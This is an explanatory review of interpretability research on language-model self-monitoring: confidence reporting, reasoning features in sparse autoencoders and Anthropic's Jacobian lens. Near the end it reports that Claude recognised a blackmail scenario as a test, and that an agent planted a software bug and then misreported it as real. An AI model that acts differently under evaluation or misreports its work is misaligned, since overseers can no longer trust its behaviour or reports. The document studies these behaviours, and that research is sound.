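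The three quiz datasets can't show whether it does, since every prompt is a factual question from a stranger. To separate the three kinds of hedge, a researcher could change the model's knowledge, the reader and the genre independently:

| Change to the prompt | Polite hedges | Conventional hedges | Hedges that report doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the fact from a reliable source | stay | stay | disappear |
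| Send the correction to a database instead of the writer | disappear | stay | stay |
| Ask for a quiz answer instead of a scientific abstract | stay | disappear | stay |

Testing all eight combinations would give the average effect of each change on a feature, as in the crossed test for hazards. A feature that represents the model's doubt should weaken when the prompt supplies the fact, but change little when the reader or the genre changes. A general hedging feature should respond to all three changes.

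Suppressing the feature would provide a further check. If this makes the editor's note blunt and also removes "may" from the guess about the bridge, the feature controls a style. Suppressing a feature that signals doubt should also change how often the model looks up the date.

### Training a model to report its confidence

The intervention by Ji and colleagues needs a measurement and a steering vector for every flagged answer. Training might instead teach a model to report its uncertainty by itself. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues tried this in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026), using four models of up to 8 billion parameters.

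The models learned to write a confidence score between 0 and 1 after each sentence. The target was the model's intrinsic confidence, which is how consistently it makes the same claim when it answers again. In the evaluations, a judge compared each sentence with 20 further answers. If 14 agreed with the sentence, 4 contradicted it and 2 did neither, the model's intrinsic confidence in it would be 1 − (4 + 2 × 0.5)/20 = 0.75. The target doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so a model that always makes the same mistake should report high confidence in it.

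In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Here the main reward was for faithfulness. With stated confidence $c_i$ and intrinsic confidence $g_i$ for each of N sentences,

$$r_{\text{faith}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - (c_i - g_i)^2\right]$$

Smaller rewards covered correct answers, the output format and calibration against the truth.

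The metacognitive part asks the model to judge its own performance. After each answer, the model estimates how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. Liu and colleagues compare this estimate, $F_{\text{pred}}$, with the share of sentences where the two differ by less than 0.1, $F_{\text{gold}}$:

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

When an answer's faithfulness is above the group average, the method multiplies its advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose an answer has two sentences and only one of its scores is close enough, so $F_{\text{gold}}$ is 0.5. An estimate of 0.9 gives a multiplier of 1.84, and a perfect estimate gives 2. A model that always estimated 0.5 would still get a multiplier of at least 1.75 on any answer. Much of the extra weight therefore goes to faithful answers regardless of how well the model judges them. A run with a constant multiplier would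 show how much the self-judgement adds.

In a separate step, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrote the answers to turn the numerical scores into hedges. It chose from phrases that people had rated as expressing about the same confidence as the score. Developers can therefore adapt the wording to a different audience or culture without retraining, but the hedges in the final text come from another model.

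### What the gains measure

The measure of faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between expressed and intrinsic confidence. A plain average would favour a model that is usually sure and always sounds sure, so Liu and colleagues give equal weight to each part of the model's range of intrinsic confidence. They call this measure cMFG*. These are averages over ten datasets:

| Model | Before training | Same training without the multiplier | With the multiplier |
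|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The gain of "up to 63%" over standard reinforcement learning comes from Qwen3-8B, for which the standard method failed. The other three models gained about 9%. After rewriting, the hedged answers scored between 0.82 and 0.85, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 when prompted to hedge precisely.

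Liu and colleagues give 0.5 as the score for random or constant confidence. That is right for a model that always states 1, if its intrinsic confidence covers the whole range. But by the same formula, a model that always states 0.5 would score about

$$1 - \int_0^1 |0.5 - v|\,dv = 0.75$$

This is better than any of the untrained models and about as good as three of the models trained without the multiplier. But the trained models do more than state a constant. In one run without the multiplier, Llama's faithfulness was 0.71 where its intrinsic confidence was lowest and 0.90 where that confidence was highest, and no constant could match intrinsic confidence that closely at both ends.

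Liu and colleagues also report that Z rose during training, which they take as a sign of better self-assessment. But Z could rise even if the self-judgements did not change. Suppose a model writes one-sentence answers and always estimates its faithfulness at 0.9. If the share of faithful answers grows from 40% to 90%, the average Z rises from 0.51 to 0.91.

### A monitoring feature or a better-calibrated style

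Training could improve these scores just by changing the scale a model uses. Suppose a model states confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 when its intrinsic confidences are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives a faithfulness of 0.60. A fixed rule that replaces each stated number with the matching intrinsic one would raise this to 1, but the new numbers would contain no more information than the old ones.

In the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu and colleagues distinguish calibration, which is how well confidence matches the chance of being right, from sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling confidence can improve calibration but doesn't change sensitivity. The equivalent check for faithfulness is whether training makes higher stated confidence correspond more often to higher intrinsic confidence.

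Even if a model gets better at ranking its answers by confidence, it might be relying only on the questions. It could learn to give low confidence to questions about obscure films and high confidence to simple sums, without using any signal of its own uncertainty. Transfer between tasks is some evidence against this. After reinforcement learning only on PopQA, which asks about facts such as who directed a film, Llama scored 0.84 on competition mathematics.

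But before that training, Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on about 1,800 answers from all ten evaluation tasks, with the intrinsic confidence written after each sentence. Without this stage, Llama still averaged about 0.80, but Qwen3-8B averaged only 0.69, less than a constant 0.5 would score. The evidence for transfer is therefore much stronger for Llama than for Qwen.

To test whether Llama's reported confidence depends on anything beyond the question, researchers could train a second model to predict Llama's intrinsic confidence from the question alone, similar to the comparison between models that Ashuach and colleagues made for errors. If the second model's predictions were as accurate as Llama's own reports, those reports would give no evidence of self-monitoring. Researchers could also teach Llama a few new facts after training it to report confidence. If Llama monitors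 its own state, its reported confidence on questions about those facts should rise at once, whereas a learned rule about obscure films would keep it low.

Researchers would need to look inside the model before and after training to find out whether training had created a monitoring feature. The model may already have a signal of its uncertainty, which training connects to the stated number, much as chat training may have connected name recognition to refusals in Gemma. If so, suppressing that signal should change the reported confidence in the trained model but not in the original, while the sampled answers stay equally varied in both. If the trained model also looked things up based on this signal, without being trained to do so, that would be good evidence of monitoring.

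## Features for hesitation and backtracking in reasoning

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of thought before they answer. They often interrupt it with remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right" and then backtrack, meaning they drop one approach and try another. A feature that became active when the model noticed a mistake, and that made it backtrack, would fit the monitoring interpretation. But a feature for the word "wait" would be active in nearly the same places.

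### Finding the features and steering them

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) observed that reasoning models consistently use words that people use when they think aloud, and hypothesised that these words correspond to moments of reasoning inside the model. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. They then used their measure, ReasonScore, to find features that are selectively active on a list of reasoning words, and interpreted these features as representing uncertainty, exploration and reflection.

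This way of choosing features can't test the hypothesis behind it. If "wait" is on the list, a feature that responds only to the word "wait" will get a high score, whether or not the model is reflecting.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, started from behaviours instead. They gave 500 tasks in ten categories to models distilled from R1 and identified several behaviours in the chains of thought, including expressing uncertainty, making up examples to test a hypothesis, and backtracking. A follow-up, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, describes a similar method for backtracking. GPT-4o marks the sentences in which R1 backtracks, and the backtracking direction is a difference between average activations, like the hedging direction in the previous section.

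Venhoff and colleagues found that steering along such directions made both of the distilled models they tested more or less likely to backtrack or express uncertainty. They conclude that linear directions mediate these behaviours.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a simpler possible explanation for the effect of steering. Steering may only make the word "wait" more likely. Once the model has written "wait", it will probably recheck its last step, because that is what usually follows the word in a chain of thought. Steering could therefore cause backtracking even if the feature represents only the word.

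### What would count as a reasoning feature

The same paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is the most thorough challenge to claims of this kind. Its three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature closely match the earlier conditions for an abstract feature. The feature must be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text, stay inactive on text with phrases such as "therefore" but no reasoning, and stay active on reworded reasoning that keeps the same logic.

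To find candidates, the researchers used contrastive selection. They took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary web text, each at most 64 tokens long, and recorded a feature's strongest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages in units of their pooled standard deviation s:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

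If a feature's strongest activation in each passage averages 9 for reasoning passages and 5 for web passages, with a standard deviation of 5, Cohen's d is 0.8. If the activations are normally distributed, a random reasoning passage activates the feature more strongly than a random web passage about 71% of the time.

The main experiments cover three layers each of Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and one layer of the distilled Llama model, for which the researchers used the dictionary by Galichin and colleagues. They ran each experiment twice, once with chains of thought for hard mathematics problems and once with answers to general questions, for a total of 14 configurations with 100 candidates each. The candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, so most of them separated the two kinds of text fairly well and met the first criterion at least roughly.

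The two datasets produced mostly different candidates. In each Gemma 3 layer, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features appeared on both lists. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on both, so many of the candidates probably reflect the style or subject of one dataset.

### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

The second criterion requires text that contains the cues but no reasoning. For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning passages. They inserted a few of these into web text, for example three into a 64-token passage, and measured how much the feature's activation rose, again as Cohen's d. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and kept the one with the largest effect.

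| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Candidates out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23–66 |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16 |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25 |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 10–55 |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each configuration responded at least slightly. In the one configuration where the researchers compared the methods, putting the tokens at the start of the passage worked best for about 70% of features, so the tokens didn't need a natural context.

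The paper presents its results as covering 22 configurations, but the range of 45–90% comes from the 14 main ones. In the other eight, which use three older models and two other ways of ranking features, the share runs from 43% to 96%. The lowest figures are for Gemma 2, where only 1–8% of candidates showed large effects. How strongly "reasoning" features depend on single words therefore varies a lot between models or their dictionaries.

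The small effects are also easy to overrate. At a d of 0.2, a passage with the inserted words activates the feature more strongly than one without them about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Such a feature might respond mostly to reasoning and only a little to its vocabulary, but the researchers excluded it from the next test. If one counts only medium and large effects, the range for the main configurations is 29–75%.

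### Counterexamples written by a language model

Gemini 3 Pro then searched for counterexamples for up to 20 of the features that passed the insertion test in each configuration. It read passages that strongly activated a feature and proposed what pattern the feature responds to. It then wrote five passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning passages that kept the content but avoided the pattern.

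A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of the maximum strength seen on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if its strongest activation was below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then judged whether the feature was genuine.

It judged none of the 248 features genuine, and it was highly confident about 236 of them. It also found no genuine features among another 117 from the three older models.

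Feature 14872 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B is typical. It is active on a solution to a problem about sharing 17 candies between two children, which begins "First, I should consider the division itself", and on a passage about tyres that begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated". It is inactive on a paraphrase of the candy problem with the line "17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind". According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects someone announcing their next steps in the first person.

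Many other published features respond to similar announcements. One is active on the pronoun "I" in phrases such as "I need to" and "I should". Another is active on the phrase "First, I need to", even in "First, I need to catch my breath". An explainer given only the reasoning passages might well label these features "planning" or "self-monitoring", because the text describes someone monitoring their own thinking.

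### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

The paper also offers a theoretical reason why an autoencoder might learn the cue and miss the reasoning. Suppose that reasoning text produces the activation

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", which is always present at strength a. The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the subject, steps and phrasing. It is spread randomly over n other directions, each orthogonal to the rest, and its average squared length is 1.

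The dictionary is perfect, with one feature for each of these directions. The only obstacle is the sparsity penalty, which has the same form as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Because the directions are at right angles, the best strength z for each one depends only on the activation x along it. It minimises

$$(x - z)^2 + \lambda |z|$$

The solution moves x towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if its size is below λ/2. The cue therefore keeps a strength of a − λ/2, however many other directions there are. The varied part has total size b spread over n directions, so each piece has size about b/√n. With enough directions, nearly all of these pieces fall below λ/2 and are set to zero.

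The theorem puts a limit on how much of the varied part survives. If φ is the standard normal density, the expected share of its energy (its squared length) that the features recover is at most

$$\frac{2\,\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

Suppose the penalty ratio λ/b is 0.4. With 25 varied dimensions, u = 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the bound is 2 × 0.242 / 1, or 48%. With 100 dimensions, u = 2 and the bound is 2 × 0.054 / 2, or 5.4%.

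The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives much lower values. The last column assumes that the cue is as strong as the varied part, so that a = b:

| Varied dimensions | Upper bound | Exact share recovered | Share of the cue's energy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 48% | 15% | 64% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 64% |

A similar result holds for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features instead of penalising their strength. If such an autoencoder keeps 10 features for 1,000 varied dimensions, it recovers at most 17% of the varied part. This mechanism differs from feature absorption because no feature here is a special case of another.

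The theorem explains why a cue has an advantage, but its model assumes much of what is in dispute. In this model, the varied part averages out to zero, so different pieces of reasoning share only the cue. If abandoning a plan always added something along a particular direction, that direction would be as stable as "wait" and just as easy to represent. The theorem therefore shows that an autoencoder will miss reasoning if reasoning has no stable direction, but experiments must determine whether it has one. The paper describes its model as simplified and as a motivation for the tests.

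### How far the negative result reaches

The criteria are strict, and searching for counterexamples makes them stricter. Even if a feature stayed active on 90% of faithful paraphrases, which would be excellent sensitivity, Gemini would have an 89% chance of finding three that fail to activate it within the 50 attempts that ten rounds allow. The search shows that exceptions exist, but the crossed test described earlier for hazards would measure how common they are.

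However, the search took at most two rounds for 75% of the 153 features whose round counts the paper reports. With ten paraphrases, the feature in this example would fail only 7% of the time. Gemini's paraphrases were not a random sample, because it wrote them to avoid a suspected pattern, but it was clearly easy to make most of these features fail.

Some of the published counterexamples are also debatable. Gemini classified the tyre passage as containing no reasoning, but deciding to look up the right pressure and then find the low tyre involves a little practical reasoning. Some paraphrases lose the reasoning they were supposed to keep. One original passage contains reasoning about which ethical issues an answer about AI should consider, but its paraphrase only states that the risks are greatest when developers collect data. A reasoning feature should be inactive on that paraphrase. Gemini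 proposed the patterns, wrote the tests and gave the verdicts, so its idea of reasoning affected every stage.

The short passages are a bigger problem for claims about backtracking, because making an attempt, finding something wrong with it and starting again seldom fits into 64 tokens. According to the paper's appendix, the texts were truncated to this length, which would leave mostly the openings, where people and models announce their plans. That may be why so many of the candidates responded to "First, I need to".

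The candidates also came from comparing reasoning text with web text, which differ in subject and format too. Comparing backtracking sentences with other sentences from the same chains of thought removes most of these differences. The study used the dictionary by Galichin and colleagues but not their method of selecting features, and it didn't test the directions that Venhoff and colleagues used for steering. Those directions come from averages with no sparsity penalty, so the theorem doesn't apply to them either.

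A small steering experiment was largely inconclusive. The researchers added each of the top three features for one Gemma layer at twice its highest strength and measured accuracy on two difficult tests. On science questions with four options, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, depending on the feature. The paper describes its steering results as minimal changes or degradations, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so that feature probably disrupted the model's output as a whole.

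The paper's result is strong for single features chosen by contrasting reasoning with other text, and the paper limits its conclusions to those features. Even a feature that separates the two very well may respond to how people introduce their reasoning rather than to the reasoning itself.

### Autoencoders that read whole passages

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), a reply to this criticism, accepts that ordinary sparse autoencoders respond too much to single words. It attributes the problem to training them to reconstruct the activation at each token, which forces them to use features to represent that token's details. Its Mean-Chunk autoencoder instead averages the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and reconstructs the average.

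Averaging over a passage's tokens should weaken a cue such as "wait" much more than it weakens content such as a change of plan. Suppose "wait" adds 10 along its direction at one token of a 100-token passage, while a change of plan adds 0.5 along another direction at every token. In the average, "wait" contributes 0.1 and the change of plan still contributes 0.5. Averaging only helps in this way if changes of plan share a direction, which the theorem's model rules out.

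Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens of text for each. They compared Mean-Chunk with two token-level autoencoders, an ordinary one and one called Temporal, which is also trained to give neighbouring tokens similar features. They drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and had a language model judge ten passages that strongly activated each feature. The model judged that 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features and 17.2% of the ordinary autoencoder's features represented a concept that no surface rule could explain.

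For the test of reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages for each of five kinds, one of which was backtracking. The researchers used 400 of them to choose the best feature in each dictionary. They set each feature's threshold so that it was active on at most 5% of a set of ordinary documents. DeepSeek then rewrote each of the remaining 100 passages in two ways:

- The **cue-free** version has new characters and events but still describes someone who gives up one course of action for another. It leaves out every word on a list of cues, as well as the words that had activated the two token-level features.
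- The **cue-only** version keeps the topic and setting, and includes the words that had activated the token-level features, but nobody in it changes course.

The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the cue-free backtracking passages, while the two token-level features each detected less than 5%. The thresholds allow up to 5% false alarms, so the token-level features did no better than they might on unrelated text. With 100 passages, the 66% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, far too small to explain the difference.

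The comparison is biased against the token-level features. DeepSeek removed the specific words that trigger those features, but not the ones that trigger the Mean-Chunk feature. If the Mean-Chunk feature depends on words such as "blocked" or "turned back", these could have stayed in the text unless they were on the general list. The cue-only passages have the same bias, because they contain words chosen to trigger the token-level features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stress test built around the baselines. They argue that someone searching for examples of reasoning needs a tool that also finds those without obvious cues.

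They also report that Mean-Chunk rejects cue-only passages. To combine the two tests, they average the share of cue-free passages that a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages that it rejects, over all five kinds of reasoning. A feature that was always or never active would score 50%. The ordinary autoencoder scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, so Temporal's features must have been active on at least 48% of the cue-only passages. Three versions of a third design, which rebuilds the average of one passage and predicts its neighbour's average, scored between 59% and 64%. Passage-level training helps, but less than the backtracking figures suggest.

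The scoring method might also favor Mean-Chunk. The researchers score a document by its strongest activation, taken across tokens for the token-level features and across passages for Mean-Chunk. When they averaged the token-level features over 128-token passages and reset the thresholds, none of Temporal's rates changed by more than five points. The ordinary feature's detection rate for the original backtracking passages fell by 31 points, and its rejection rate for cue-only passages rose by 24. So averaging after training doesn't seem to reproduce the benefit of averaging before it. But the researchers kept the features they had already chosen, and a new search might have found better ones for the averaged scores.

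The Mean-Chunk feature misses about a third of the cue-free passages, so it would probably also fail the ICML paper's search for counterexamples. But this single feature can detect most changes of plan that lack the usual words, so the passages seem to have more in common than their cues. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of the theorem.

### Reading about backtracking and doing it

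None of these tests shows whether a feature tracks the model's own reasoning. In the cue-free passages, the model only reads about a character who changes plans, so a feature active there may represent the topic of changing plans. The ICML study also measured activations on text the model was reading. Neither study varied whether the model itself had made a mistake.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, the follow-up to the work by Venhoff and colleagues, examines more directly what makes a model backtrack while it writes. It reports a direction that is present in both a base model and the reasoning model trained from it. Steering along this direction makes the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. The paper suggests that the base model already represents some concept that precedes backtracking, and that only the reasoning model has learned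 to backtrack in response to it.

This result counts against the simplest explanation, that the direction merely promotes the word "wait". A direction that did only that would probably do so in both models, since the reasoning model starts from the base model's weights. The result also resembles the finding in Gemma that features for unknown names from a base model controlled refusals in the chat model. But the concept the direction represents could be anything that tends to come before a change of approach, such as the end of a calculation or a long stretch without progress, and it need not involve detecting an error.

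Researchers could test whether a direction associated with backtracking tracks the model's detection of errors by taking chains of thought the model wrote and changing one step to make it wrong. If it does, the direction should become more active after the wrong step than after the original one, before any word such as "wait" appears. Suppressing it should then leave more of the planted errors uncorrected, even when the model isn't allowed to write "wait". If the direction is equally active after right and wrong steps, the model may be pausing whether or not it has detected an error.

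## Self-monitoring in what the Jacobian lens reads

To find out whether a model has noticed a mistake before it writes "wait", researchers need to see which words it is inclined to say but has not said. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool for this, the Jacobian lens (or J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens picks up words such as "BUT" and "damn" at points where the visible text shows no sign of trouble. The researchers interpret these words, with varying confidence, as evidence that the model monitors its own behaviour.

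### From an activation to a list of words

Changing the residual stream at one layer and one token changes the final layer's activations at that token and every later one. For small changes the relationship is nearly linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes it.

A Jacobian from a single text mixes two things: what the activation generally disposes the model to say, and how the model happens to use it in that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over token positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

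$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last steps, which are normalisation and the unembedding matrix W:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\right)$$

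Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting them gives a ranked list of the tokens that the activation makes more likely, now or later, in an average context.

Averaging the Jacobian over texts can change which word the lens ranks first. As a toy example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and the scores for "bridge" and "error" are its first and second coordinates. In one text the Jacobian multiplies the coordinates by 4 and 1, and in another by −2 and 3, so on average it multiplies them by 1 and 2. The average Jacobian turns the activation (3, 2) into (3, 4), which ranks "error" first. The Jacobian from the first text alone would turn it into (12, 2), which ranks "bridge" first.

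The lists of promoted tokens on Neuronpedia come from a simpler method, the logit lens, which leaves out $J_\ell$. It works well in late layers but mostly returns fragments in earlier ones, because they represent things in different coordinates. In six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, such as an intermediate sum, the J-lens found that step more reliably than the logit lens.

The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so each direction already has a word as its label. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, these directions don't depend on a dictionary's size or seed. The two methods also provide different information about a direction. One autoencoder feature was most active on scientific prose about bismuth, graph algorithms and the Hubble constant, so an explainer might label it "technical writing". But its top J-lens words included "fake", "fraud" and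 "suspicious". The feature was in fact active on hoax papers, and also on an artificial test in which Claude has an opportunity to blackmail someone. Steering against it reduced the number of runs in which Claude remarked that the scenario was a test from 28 of 50 to 10.

### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so weighted sums of J-lens vectors can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space. This component never explains more than 10% of the variance.

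Readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they predict the next token. In the layers between, they often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout contains "spider". Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changes the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps gave the intended answer on 70% of 50 similar prompts.

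The paper compares the J-space to a global workspace, a concept from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain's many specialised processes work separately, and information becomes conscious when a shared channel makes it available to all of them. For metacognition, the swaps matter more than this analogy because they show that later processing uses at least some of what the lens finds.

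### A bug and a count to five

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that "ERROR" appears in the J-space when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out. For the full paper, the researchers also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, using an extension of the lens that produces phrases. Just before a faulty function's return line, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". When the researchers let Haiku continue the text from the same point, it just wrote the return line. The phrases describe the fault correctly, except that Python raises a RuntimeError in this case, not a TypeError.

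This resembles the 2024 code error feature but has been tested less. The researchers don't report testing a matched version of the code without the bug or intervening on the readout. The bug is also in text the model is reading, so the result fits the topic interpretation.

In another example, Sonnet 4.5 is asked to "Count to five and introspect deeply". As it counts, "halfway" and "done" appear in the readouts, though neither word is in the prompt or the answer. But anyone reading the output could also see that the model was halfway, so tracking progress here requires no access to an internal state. Gurnee and colleagues present this as an illustration of how to use the lens and describe no control or intervention for it.

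A third prompt asks Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out an unrelated sentence, "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The readouts contain "orange", along with "thinking", "focused" and "imagery", which describe the mental task. Without any instruction, the target concept almost never appears, but mentioning it in the prompt without asking Claude to think about it was nearly as effective as asking Claude to concentrate on it. The researchers counted only the target concepts in this comparison, not words such as "thinking", so those words could be an echo of the instruction.

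### "BUT" after an unwanted choice

The next experiment depends on Claude's preferences, which aren't in the text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. Where it had a clear preference, they asked again but started its answer for it with the option it had rejected. They applied the lens immediately after the words "Option A" or "Option B".

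"BUT" was prominent at that point. It was much weaker when the researchers chose the option Claude preferred. This control matters because a model trained to give balanced answers might be ready to add "but" after any choice on a contested question. "BUT" was also much weaker after a factual error, such as a wrong capital city, and after an obviously wrong preference attributed to someone else, such as a cost-of-living campaigner wanting food to cost more. A wrong capital should be unexpected too, so surprise alone doesn't explain the word.

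Claude hardly ever voiced the objection. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and in 11% it ended its turn. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. When the error was factual or misstated another person's preference, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

This is reasonable evidence for the state reading, since the readout depended on whether the choice agreed with the model's own preference. It is weaker evidence that the model judged its answer wrong. "But" is a natural next word after a choice the speaker would not have made, and the lens is designed to find words the model is disposed to say. The monitoring reading also requires some other process to use the signal, and the researchers did not remove the "BUT" vector to look for one. If removing it made Claude end its turn less often, that would suggest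 the conflict affects what Claude does even when Claude does not object.

### "damn" after a forbidden thought

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, and something similar happens in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied the sentence about the painting. It copied the sentence perfectly, but both "bridge" and "damn" appeared in the Jacobian lens readout.

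They repeated this with 40 concepts and compared it with an instruction to think about the concept. They also ran both versions on the base model, before the post-training that turns it into the assistant called Claude. The table shows the share of trials in which a word was among the top five at any copied token:

| Model and instruction | Words beginning with "fail" | "damn" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, told not to think about it | 93% | 82% |
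| Base model, told not to think about it | 17% | 30% |
| Either model, told to think about it | 0% | 0% |

The words are specific to the instruction not to think about something. Counting a word at any token and in many layers gives it many chances to appear, but it had just as many in the bottom row.

It is unclear whether they are specific to *failing*, because the forbidden concept reached the top five in nearly every trial, leaving hardly any successes to compare with the failures. A prompt that forbids a thought might activate the idea of failure whether or not the model then fails. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point and only tentatively call the result a trace of metacognition. Anthropic is less cautious in its summary, writing that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails".

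Researchers could use the lens to help settle this by removing the forbidden concept's vector while Claude copies the sentence, so that the suppression succeeds. "Damn" should then disappear if it tracks the failure, but stay if it comes from the instruction. They could also use a milder instruction. Telling Claude that the concept "is irrelevant to this task" kept the concept out of the readouts more often than a bare mention did, so suppression should succeed in some of those trials without removing the vector.

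### What post-training changes

The base model already has a J-space, but post-training changes what appears in it. In one prompt, a user has taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and mentions that the pain is gone. While Claude is still reading that sentence, its readout contains "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose is a standard 1,000 mg, it contains "safely", "safe" and "maximum". The base model's readout contains "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Gurnee and colleagues found the same tendency in small sets of prompts about hazards and bereavement, and concluded that post-training gives the J-space the assistant's point of view.

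Researchers also used the Jacobian lens to look for signs that Claude registers when it is not behaving like itself. They gave it 40 characters to play, from a demon to a poet, and 12 conversations in which the assistant gradually drifts away from its usual character. In both settings, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the lens's readout at the start of Claude's turn, but not when the system prompt identified it as Claude, and never in the base model. In the first setting, the request to play a character could explain "fictional". The drifting conversations are better evidence because the change builds up gradually, but another model wrote them, so Claude may have been reacting to text it would not have written.

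For "BUT", the comparison with the base model is less informative than it looks, because the researchers took the preferences from Claude. The base model may not share them, in which case it had nothing to object to. For "damn", the base model's rate of 30% suggests that post-training strengthened an existing tendency.

Post-training could also produce such words by teaching the assistant how to talk about its own conduct. The researchers tested a version of this idea. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which drew on a set of ethical principles. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead, and asked for a progress report. They did not ask it to reflect, but words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more common in its J-space. Its average dishonesty score,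 where 0 means a full admission and 1 means presenting the planted bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the vectors for 176 of these words raised the score to 0.22.

So words that a model learns for discussing its conduct can help regulate its behavior. The "BUT" and "damn" experiments did not show this kind of control, although in this case the researchers had introduced the words through training.

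### Injected thoughts

Researchers can find a word in a model's activations even when the model cannot report it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, who also worked on the J-lens, tested whether a model could report such internal states by injecting concepts into its activations and asking what it detected. To count as introspection, a report should be true, depend on the internal state, and not be something the model could infer from its own earlier text.

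Gurnee and colleagues adapted the method. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report what it detected. They then wrote the start of its answer, saying that it had detected a thought, and left Claude to name the thought. When they had injected nothing, Claude's most likely answer was "elephant", a word that had already appeared in the J-lens readout while Claude was reading the question.

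Adding the "lightning" vector throughout the question made Claude name lightning instead. Across 100 concepts, Claude named the injected one in most trials. The injection did not make Claude say "lightning" earlier in its answer, so it could not have picked the word up from its own text. Another experiment identified some of the attention heads involved. Disabling the 1% of heads that best relay J-space content between tokens lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not lower it.

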